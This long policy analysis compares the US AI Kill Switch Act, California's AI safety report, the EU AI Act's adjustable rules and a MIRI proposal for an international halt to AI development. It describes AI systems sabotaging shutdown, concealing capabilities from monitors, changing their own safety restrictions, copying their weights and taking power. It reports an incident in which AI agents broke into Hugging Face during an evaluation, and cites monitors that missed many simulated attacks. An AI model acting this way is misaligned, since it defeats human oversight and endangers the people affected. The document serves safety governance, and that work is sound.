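The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to third parties through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial use.

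Revenue from products that incorporate a model counts, so a large software company that builds on another developer's model could also be covered. A start-up with an equally capable model but few customers would not be, even though revenue has little to do with whether engineers can control a model.

The price test could also drop models from coverage as computing gets cheaper. If a developer used $150 million worth of computing and cloud prices then halved, the same computing would cost $75 million, and the model might no longer be covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill would require the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, much as Winter and Bullock recommend. But the secretary could not redefine an incident, so only Congress could fix a badly drafted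 trigger.

### What counts as an incident

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence agency. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
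3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so officials could act on the others before anyone is hurt. But the definition of loss of control is very broad. An AI agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task faster might count as pursuing an unintended goal. Most officials would ignore such a case, but one who wanted to punish the developer could use it as a reason.

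None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because testers often try to provoke concealment and sabotage, and companies would have a reason to test less if provoking them could lead to a shutdown order.

### From throttling to shutdown

The secretary would have to require covered companies, within 90 days of enactment, to maintain the ability to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

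The secretary must consider a graduated framework for responding to credible evidence that an incident might happen. A company might slow the system, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors present this framework as one of the bill's main features, but the bill only requires the secretary to consider it.

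The secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a credible risk is not enough. Before making that determination, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has to agree. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The emergency measures listed in the bill all apply to models that are already running or available to users, and none stops a training run. The list is not exhaustive, so a secretary could argue that halting training was a proportionate response. A company could reply that Congress would have mentioned training if it had meant to include it. Leaving the question to a court is risky, because several of the failures of 2026 occurred before developers had released the models.

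A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights makes a shutdown reversible, because the company can later restart the same model. However, someone could still steal the weights and run the model elsewhere.

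After giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of violations would cost $500 million, a year's revenue for the smallest covered company. A far larger company might decide it could afford the fine, but the secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue.

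### No expiry date or release condition

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to petition the secretary for reconsideration, and it must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the petition counts as denied, so this stage can end within a week without any explanation of why the order should stand.

The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. When Anthropic challenged its supply-chain designation, the same court refused to suspend it and took 200 days to rule.

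The bill sets no expiry date or release condition for an order. A secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but would have no duty to do so once the danger had ended. If a company repaired the fault three weeks after the order, the 48-hour period for a petition would have passed, and a court would mainly consider whether the secretary was right to issue the order. The company would have no set procedure for showing that its model was now safe.

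Congress could correct this by making each order lapse after a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless the secretary renewed it with new written findings. Officials would then have to keep justifying a shutdown, but could extend it for as long as the danger lasted.

The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Hegseth's six identical letters about Anthropic show that such a duty may achieve little. The public might learn even less, because under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submit.

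### Whether the July attack would have counted

The sponsors say their bill addresses both the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the problem behind the June export controls. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The attack probably influenced the bill's timing more than its definitions, which fit the attack poorly.

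The first doubt is whether OpenAI counts as a covered company. It sells access to large models and earns far more than $500 million, so it qualifies if "such technology" refers to large models in general. But OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If a court applied the definition to each model separately, OpenAI would not be covered for a model with no customers or revenue.

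The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". On the most natural reading, this was structured testing, so the secretary could not have issued an order.

A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define or limit to controlled environments. Even if the lawyer won this argument, OpenAI could dispute whether the agents' goal was unintended, since it had told them to look for ways to break into computers.

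The attack therefore probably would not have met the trigger. Congress could remove most of the doubt by excluding tests only while they stay inside their controlled environment and by explicitly covering unreleased models.

The June case hardly fits the bill's terms any better. Officials were worried about what hackers might do with a jailbroken Fable 5, but the bill would have required the secretary to find that a covered incident had already occurred. The sponsors are right that the export controls were an awkward tool, but their bill as drafted might not have given officials a better one.

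### How Newsom changed his mind

Two years earlier, California came close to requiring the largest developers to build a kill switch and submit to outside audits under SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

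Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he thought the bill might hold back innovation at large companies. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. The following year he signed the narrower SB 53.

In September 2026, after the attacks by AI agents, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger rules by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* notes that his order revived some ideas he had vetoed, including the kill switch. Newsom was arguably responding to new evidence, as a conditional policy is supposed to, but that evidence came from attacks on real companies. If SB 1047 had become law, developers would have had two years to build and practise shutdown procedures.

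It is less clear that the veto made the July attack worse. The report's proposals on detection, reporting and containment may matter more than the switch, because a company has no reason to use the switch if it doesn't notice an attack.

### What California's officials could do

California's Government Operations Agency prepared the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts on technology and its governance. The governor's office summarised it on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

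The developer would have to respond first. State officials could order a shutdown if the developer refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to CalMatters. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that could remove the threat, and lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed.

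An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. California's proposal therefore has a release condition, which the federal bill lacks.

The trigger still leaves a lot to officials' judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that unless lawmakers define what evidence is enough, officials will have to decide under pressure. The release condition also relies on their judgement. A model that conceals its abilities might look safe soon after an incident, so officials could lift the order too early. Overly cautious officials could keep calling the danger imminent until a court disagreed.

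Developers would also have to prepare shutdown procedures before an emergency. They would work with cloud providers on how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. An independent evaluator would check each company's plan, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The company would have to test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, and whether an outsider could reach the shutdown controls.

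California would also shorten the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Companies would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody. Faster reports matter because officials cannot judge whether a danger is imminent if they learn about it two weeks later.

State-licensed evaluators would supply much of the evidence and give officials their unredacted findings. Evaluators who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to offend them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies. The report suggests that the state could assign evaluators itself. Under its proposal, the state could also revoke the licence of any evaluator that was no longer independent or competent.

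### Limits on AI that develops AI

The report also proposes a power, absent from the Kill Switch Act, to limit recursive self-improvement. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much they devote to AI systems that do AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. Unlike a shutdown of public access, the measure would apply to work inside a company before any new model had users.

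A cap on the share of a company's computing used for automated research does not limit the total amount of that research. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with 100 units of computing can use 20 for research, and if it expands to 200 units, it can use 40. More efficient methods would also allow more research under the same cap. California could limit the absolute amount of computing instead, but it would have to revise the limit as chips and methods improved.

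Companies might also evade a cap by calling automated research something else. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and supports the plan, says the law will need a definition of AI research that prevents this. Such a definition is hard to write because the same agent might both repair a customer product and improve training software. A definition broad enough to prevent evasion would also restrict ordinary programming.

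The cap has the least certain political support of any part of the plan. Wiblin notes that when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, reporting and shutdown authority but not the cap.

### The two proposals compared

| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | California report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies earning $500 million from systems built with over $100 million of computing | Large frontier developers |
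| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | Evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control, if the developer fails to act |
| Action | Proportionate steps, up to shutdown of a running system | Least restrictive effective measure, up to shutdown |
| Training | Not among the listed actions | Included in shutdown procedures; possible cap on automated AI research |
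| Holder | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | State officials |
| Release condition | None | End of the imminent danger |
| Check | Five-day reconsideration, D.C. Circuit, report to Congress | Court review, possible temporary suspension, later investigation |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for imminent catastrophe |

California's proposal protects better against loss of control because it permits earlier action and covers development. It also relies more on officials' judgment, because they would have to predict a catastrophe instead of establishing that an event had happened. The federal bill has a more detailed trigger but weaker limits on how long an order can last.

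### Political misuse

A politician could use a shutdown order against a company he dislikes. The president can fire the Homeland Security Secretary and both officials whom the secretary must consult. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, a company might reasonably doubt that these three officials would restrain one another. The broad definition of loss of control would also make a pretext easier to find.

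Lieu defends the bill as a targeted safety measure that would not dictate how companies build models or stop them from doing so, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The sponsors also want government to have a "clear authority and process". A process with listed incidents, a report to Congress and a named court improves on an unexplained export directive. It protects less against an order that is lawful at first but stays in force for political reasons.

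The bill also leaves the older powers in place, so officials could still use export controls. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Commerce Department has claimed broad authority to regulate access to AI models.

State officials have political interests too. Many expect Newsom to run for president, and some of the companies he regulates are among California's largest. A judge could check an order against the requirement to use the least restrictive measure, and quickly suspending an unjustified order would limit the damage. But judges may defer to an official who claims that thousands of lives are in danger.

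Officials with shutdown powers could do as much harm through poor judgement as through bad motives. They would have to work out quickly whether a model had concealed something or merely malfunctioned. In its criticism of a federal order on testing AI, the Brennan Center wrote that cuts had eliminated decades of in-house expertise on cybersecurity threats. Without enough qualified staff, officials would raise more false alarms and miss more warnings.

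### Services that depend on a model

Companies increasingly build their operations on a few frontier models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown order could interrupt those businesses unless they have another model ready. If hospitals, banks or power companies depend on the model, shutting it down over a false alarm could endanger people.

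The federal bill only partly addresses the harm that a shutdown could do. When writing rules about shutdown capability, the secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of switching to a backup or an earlier model. The bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which is different from weighing the harm that the shutdown would do. California's rule of using the least restrictive measure would at least push officials to disable one dangerous function before turning off an entire model.

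Supporters of the bill reply that a reliable shutdown mechanism will make customers more willing to use AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Their argument is plausible if the customer or developer controls the mechanism, but a bank may be less reassured by one that a government can use without warning. The bill would therefore be easier to defend if it required covered companies to practise moving important customers to a backup.

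### Copies beyond reach

A shutdown order works only on machines its recipient controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that the strongest systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point. If a model copies itself to a server abroad, or its developer has already published the weights, the order may stop the official service but leave other copies running. California's report acknowledges that models on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

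The federal bill requires the secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how developers make weights available, but changing a definition does not retrieve weights that have already been downloaded. Both proposals therefore work best before a model's weights leave the developer's control. California's proposal has an advantage here because it has an earlier trigger and requires testing whether a model can copy its weights elsewhere.

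Early action also depends on detecting the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and detected only eight attacks in all ten. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is the company's own retrospective judgement. A government that waits for companies to report incidents will not learn about those their monitors fail to detect.

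Lieu's case for the bill holds even if a shutdown could not stop every escaped copy, because a partial shutdown could still slow an attack or stop a model that had malfunctioned without spreading. ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls it a step in the right direction but says extinction risk from superintelligent AI needs further measures.

### Conflicting state and federal orders

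If the federal government and California both ordered a model shut down, there would be little conflict, because the company could follow the stricter order. If the federal government then lifted its order but California did not, the company could not fully restore the service. A more serious problem would arise if a federal agency demanded continued access for defence while California ordered a shutdown. Federal law would prevail if the two demands conflicted, but a court might need time to decide whether they did.

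The Kill Switch Act does not generally displace state law. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would, as introduced, bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that an earlier draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Under this sunset clause, states would have regained their powers automatically unless Congress renewed the preemption.

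The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would cover development that the Kill Switch Act does not clearly reach. If Congress passed both bills, two departments could give the same company different orders.

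Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he opposes making that standard a ceiling. Newsom also wants Congress to use California's framework as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws that are more protective. The revised act would preserve California's power but would not settle who decides when a suspended model may return.

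Companies could also challenge a California law directly. Wiblin expects them to argue that it restricts free speech, regulates conduct outside the state or denies them due process when officials order a shutdown. The possibility of a quick court hearing should help California answer the due-process claim.

### The voluntary alternative and the state of the bills

President Trump has preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures give officials no new power to misuse, and could help a willing company find problems early. But nobody can enforce the accord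 in court, so it provides no way to shut down a model if its developer refuses.

On 26 November the Kill Switch Act, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session between the November election and 3 January, when the new Congress begins. If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced. The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats will control the House and Lieu will join their leadership as caucus chair. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch but opposes a moratorium on AI development. Wiblin thinks that strong AI rules would need enough votes to override a presidential veto and that Congress does not yet have them.

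In California, the recommendations were not yet law in early December, and legislators were due to return on 7 December. Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Even if they pass a bill early in 2027, by default it would not take effect until January 2028.

Legislators could make the law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but Wiblin warns that the higher requirement could make the strongest provisions harder to pass. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a simple majority would be enough, but the law would take effect about three months after the session ended.

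## Adjustable thresholds and delayed duties in the EU AI Act

An EU shutdown power took effect on 2 August 2026, while Congress and California were still considering their own. It is part of the AI Act, an EU law that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for high-risk AI systems, which are products and services in which an AI mistake could seriously harm someone, as in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Legislators expected parts of the Act to become outdated, so they let the European Commission, the EU's executive, change some of them without a new law.

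### A threshold the Commission can move

The provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point arithmetic operations.

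A fixed threshold for training computation soon stops distinguishing frontier models from others. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites an estimate that training computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about a year and a half.

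The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law under powers the legislature has given the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the provision, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it.

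The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that the Commission could also add thresholds. This makes the category relative, so if the Commission raises the threshold as the frontier advances, an older model could lose its systemic-risk status without becoming any safer. That is reasonable if society has meanwhile learned to cope with what the model can do, but Article 51 does not require the Commission to check whether it has.

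### Adding and removing single models

Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. Under Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated.

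The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include how many users the model has and which tools it can use. Designation partly corrects the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that it can miss a powerful model trained with little compute.

Six months or more after a model is designated, its provider can ask the Commission to remove the designation if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable procedure for a company that repairs its model after an order. But the European procedure is slow, and the Commission may decline to reassess the model.

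### What Parliament and the Council can block

The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses. It can add a use in an area the Act already covers, such as employment or law enforcement, if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Adding a new area requires legislation.

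The European Parliament and the Council, in which ministers represent the member states, can each block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time, although those already in force remain valid. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates these rules.

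This arrangement resembles the legislative veto that the US Supreme Court rejected in 1983. It also weakens the ratchet that Justice Gorsuch described, because the Commission, unlike a US president, cannot veto a revocation.

The Commission's power to change the threshold and the list lasts for five years from August 2024. It then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Under a sunset clause, the power would instead lapse if legislators did nothing.

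Neither the European Parliament nor the Council can veto the designation of a single model, because a designation is an individual decision and not a delegated act. A provider that disagrees has to go to the EU's courts. The Commission can therefore act quickly on one model, but elected politicians have less control over the decisions that would be easiest to aim at a particular company.

### Restricting or recalling a model

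Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request under Article 93 of the Act that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts, it can make the offer binding and close the case.

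Under Article 93, the Commission need only find a restriction or recall "necessary and appropriate" to order it. By contrast, before ordering a provider to reduce a model's risks under the same article, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The wording for recalls lets officials act on early evidence but gives a provider little to argue against in court. The article also sets no condition for lifting a restriction or recall, so a provider that has repaired its model has no set route back to the market.

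It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power under Article 93. The Omnibus requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to publish decisions that an AI system breaks the law. Article 93 contains no such duty for models, so outsiders might never learn of a request if the provider complied without announcing it.

The power in Article 93 would do more against misuse within the EU than against loss of control. It can take a model off the European market, but an American developer could keep running the model on its own servers and selling it elsewhere. Like the Kill Switch Act, the article does not mention halting a training run.

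### How the Digital Omnibus lost its condition

The Commission's largest proposed change to the Act concerned when the duties for high-risk systems would start. These duties include requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a year later to AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

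By 2025, European standards bodies were behind schedule on the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some member states still had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025), the European Commission suggested making the duties' start date conditional. Once it decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, the duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products. If it made no such decision in time, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

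Parliament and the Council kept the two latest dates and had removed the condition by 16 June 2026, when the European Parliament (2026) adopted a text identical to the final law. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the duties would have applied.

The table compares the two versions, using invented dates for the Commission's decision.

| Commission finds support adequate | Start under the proposal | Start under the adopted law |
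|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Stand-alone: 1 July 2027; products: 1 January 2028 | Stand-alone: 2 December 2027; products: 2 August 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | Stand-alone: 2 December 2027; products: 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Never | Stand-alone: 2 December 2027; products: 2 August 2028 | The same |

If the standards were delayed again, the duties would start on the same dates under both versions, even if the standards were still unfinished. The condition could only have made the duties start earlier. By removing it, legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for dates that companies could plan around.

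The official texts do not say outright why lawmakers dropped the condition. The proposal and the adopted law describe the delays in almost the same words, but the proposal then sets out the Commission's mechanism, while the law simply sets the dates. The law then tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in good time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". Parliament's press release, republished as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, says the postponement was meant "to prevent legal uncertainty", which explains the postponement better than it explains the loss of the condition. Legal certainty is still the most likely reason for dropping the condition, because under the proposal the maker of a hiring tool might have learned only six months ahead that its duties were about to begin.

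The condition was also weak as a trigger because, unlike a fixed date, it would have relied on the Commission to judge whether support was adequate. The Commission was responsible for much of that support, and the proposal let it count its own guidelines as well as formal standards. It could have declared the support adequate too early to avoid embarrassment, or too late under pressure from companies.

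Only new legislation can move the dates again, because the Commission has no delegated power over them. But the Omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months, so a company that expects another postponement has a recent precedent.

Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the law, its provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Frequent updates will end many exemptions sooner, but the delay gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid redesigning them afterwards.

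### What evidence should prompt a change

Kolt and colleagues compared how four frameworks provide for their own revision: the AI Act, a voluntary American standard, Chinese rules on generative AI and President Biden's 2023 executive order. They found that none specifies what type of information should lead to a change. For example, they say it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list or removing one.

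The AI Act tells the Commission to consider, among other things, how widely people use a system and whether it has already caused harm. But it does not say how much harm is enough, or how far algorithms must improve before a new compute threshold becomes "necessary". The Commission could leave the compute threshold unchanged for years, and a critic would struggle to show that it had broken the law.

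Kolt and colleagues do not think the vagueness is necessarily a defect, because no list can anticipate every development and regulators need room to respond to surprises. They also want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from attacks on a model, when harm could spread quickly. The harm from waiting may then multiply, while the harm from acting early grows only steadily. A strict list of required evidence could prevent such early action.

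Legislators could keep this flexibility and make inaction visible by specifying which events require the Commission to make a decision, while leaving the outcome open. For example, if a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations matched one trained with more on agreed tests, the Commission might have three months to change the threshold or publish its reasons for leaving it. Developers could try to influence the tests, but they would find it harder to benefit from the Commission's inaction.

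### Industry pressure or missing standards

The obvious criticism of the Omnibus is that an adjustable law has so far mainly given companies more time. The Commission presented the proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. It estimated that the package could save between €297 million and €433 million, but its explanatory memorandum did not estimate the harm that unregulated systems might do during the delay. The Commission also carried out no formal impact assessment, calling the amendments "technical in nature" even though they include a 16-month postponement for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

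This does not prove that companies dictated the result. The European Commission consulted widely and held many private meetings with interested parties, but its summary does not separate what companies wanted from what others wanted. The standards and authorities were also in fact missing, and European institutions were largely to blame.

The defence that companies cannot meet their duties without standards is partly right. Some products need approval from an independent certifier, and if governments have not authorised enough certifiers, a company may be unable to sell a safe product legally. Makers of systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits face a similar problem, because they need an independent certifier unless they follow official standards.

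The defence is weaker for most other stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit. Their providers assess their own compliance, and standards are a convenient but optional way to show it. Without standards, a provider would have to decide for itself what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is expensive and risky but possible. The Omnibus refers to higher costs and threats to effective application, but does not describe compliance as impossible.

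Legislators also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026, they banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, citing how widespread such systems had become. The Commission had wanted to give existing image and text generators until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial, but legislators moved the deadline forward to December 2026. The National Law Review therefore calls it a mistake to treat the Omnibus as "a broad pause". Criticism of postponement applies much more to the high-risk duties than to the Act as a whole.

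Legislators delayed those duties on evidence that institutions were not ready, and the recitals cite no finding that the systems had become less dangerous. Unreadiness is a good reason to postpone requirements that depend on a certifier or a standard. But companies need neither to keep activity logs or tell customers about a system's known limits, so legislators could have started those two duties in August 2026 and delayed the rest.

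## Preparing an international halt to AI development

The European Commission can take a model off the European market, and California may soon be able to order a shutdown, but neither can stop a developer in another country from training the next model. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work, wants states to build the means to stop frontier development everywhere. The team calls the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch" and their use a "Halt". Governments could build the switch first and decide later whether to use it, so it is the kind of option Winter and Bullock recommend. Unlike Winter and Bullock, the team expects that governments will need to use it, possibly for decades.

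### Four trajectories

Barnett and Scher compare four courses that AI development could take. Under light touch, governments leave most decisions to the companies. In a US national project, Washington races to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than human experts in every field, and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Under threat of sabotage, rival states keep one another's AI weak by threatening to damage any project that goes too far. Under off switch and halt, states cooperate to build the switch and then probably use it. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

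| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher reject a light-touch approach because it lets companies race one another while foreign governments steal their models. They also doubt it can last, since no government will leave a technology with such military importance to private firms. Some people hope to make this approach safe by investing heavily in defensive technology, but Barnett and Scher think some weapons, such as biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against.

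A national project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war with the countries it was trying to overtake, and control AI systems that were improving themselves. MIRI's *Summary* of the argument, updated to April 2026, adds that even a clear American victory would not last, because the models would eventually take power themselves. This claim depends on the team's view that nobody knows how to give an advanced AI system reliable goals. A reader who rejects that view still has to deal with the risks of war and a domestic power grab.

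A strategy of threatening sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It works only if each state can see what its rivals are building and can disrupt it before they gain a decisive advantage. Security at AI companies would therefore have to keep out terrorists while still letting in foreign spies. An attack on a data centre could also start a war. And a state might build a dangerous system for purely commercial reasons without alarming its rivals enough to provoke sabotage. If states tried to fix these problems by agreeing to inspect one another's projects, they would already have much of what they need for an off switch.

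Barnett and Scher call even the team's preferred course difficult to implement, slow to deliver the benefits of AI, and "not a complete strategy", because it gains time without settling how to use it.

Governments might use the switch after an AI disaster persuaded them that something worse was coming, or they might act beforehand because no such warning is guaranteed. In MIRI's account, they would begin with a short pause to deal with the immediate danger and then negotiate a long moratorium. If the United States were confident that other countries' AI was not yet a threat, it might pause alone at first and use its own pause to press for a global one. Narrow AI, such as a system for medical research, could continue throughout.

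### The technical capacities

A halt can restrict training, inference, or post-training (further adjustment of a model after its main training). Which restriction matters most depends on how late governments act. A limit on training may be enough if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, officials also have to control the computers that could run it, and many more computers can run a model than can train one.

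*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could contribute to a halt and grades how ready each is. Fifteen face no technological obstacle, twelve need significant work, and eight have no working prototype. The table gives examples.

| Task | Ready | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres | Gather chips in declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
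| Control production | Detect new factories; shut factories verifiably | Restrict equipment and materials | Confirm that new chips contain built-in controls |
| Monitor use | Controls at data centres | Decide which data centres to monitor | Controls in chips or software; limits on consumer computers |
| Stop models spreading | Limit open release | Protect weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware |
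| Limit research | Track key researchers | Define and ban dangerous research | |

The grades are preliminary and measure only technical readiness. They don't account for political obstacles, such as the difficulty of persuading a government to close a new chip factory, even though the factory is easy to spot. The measures that are ready mostly involve people visiting buildings and checking records. Those that would make a halt less intrusive, such as chips with built-in enforcement, are the least developed. A halt called soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors and shut down more legitimate work than one called after years of preparation.

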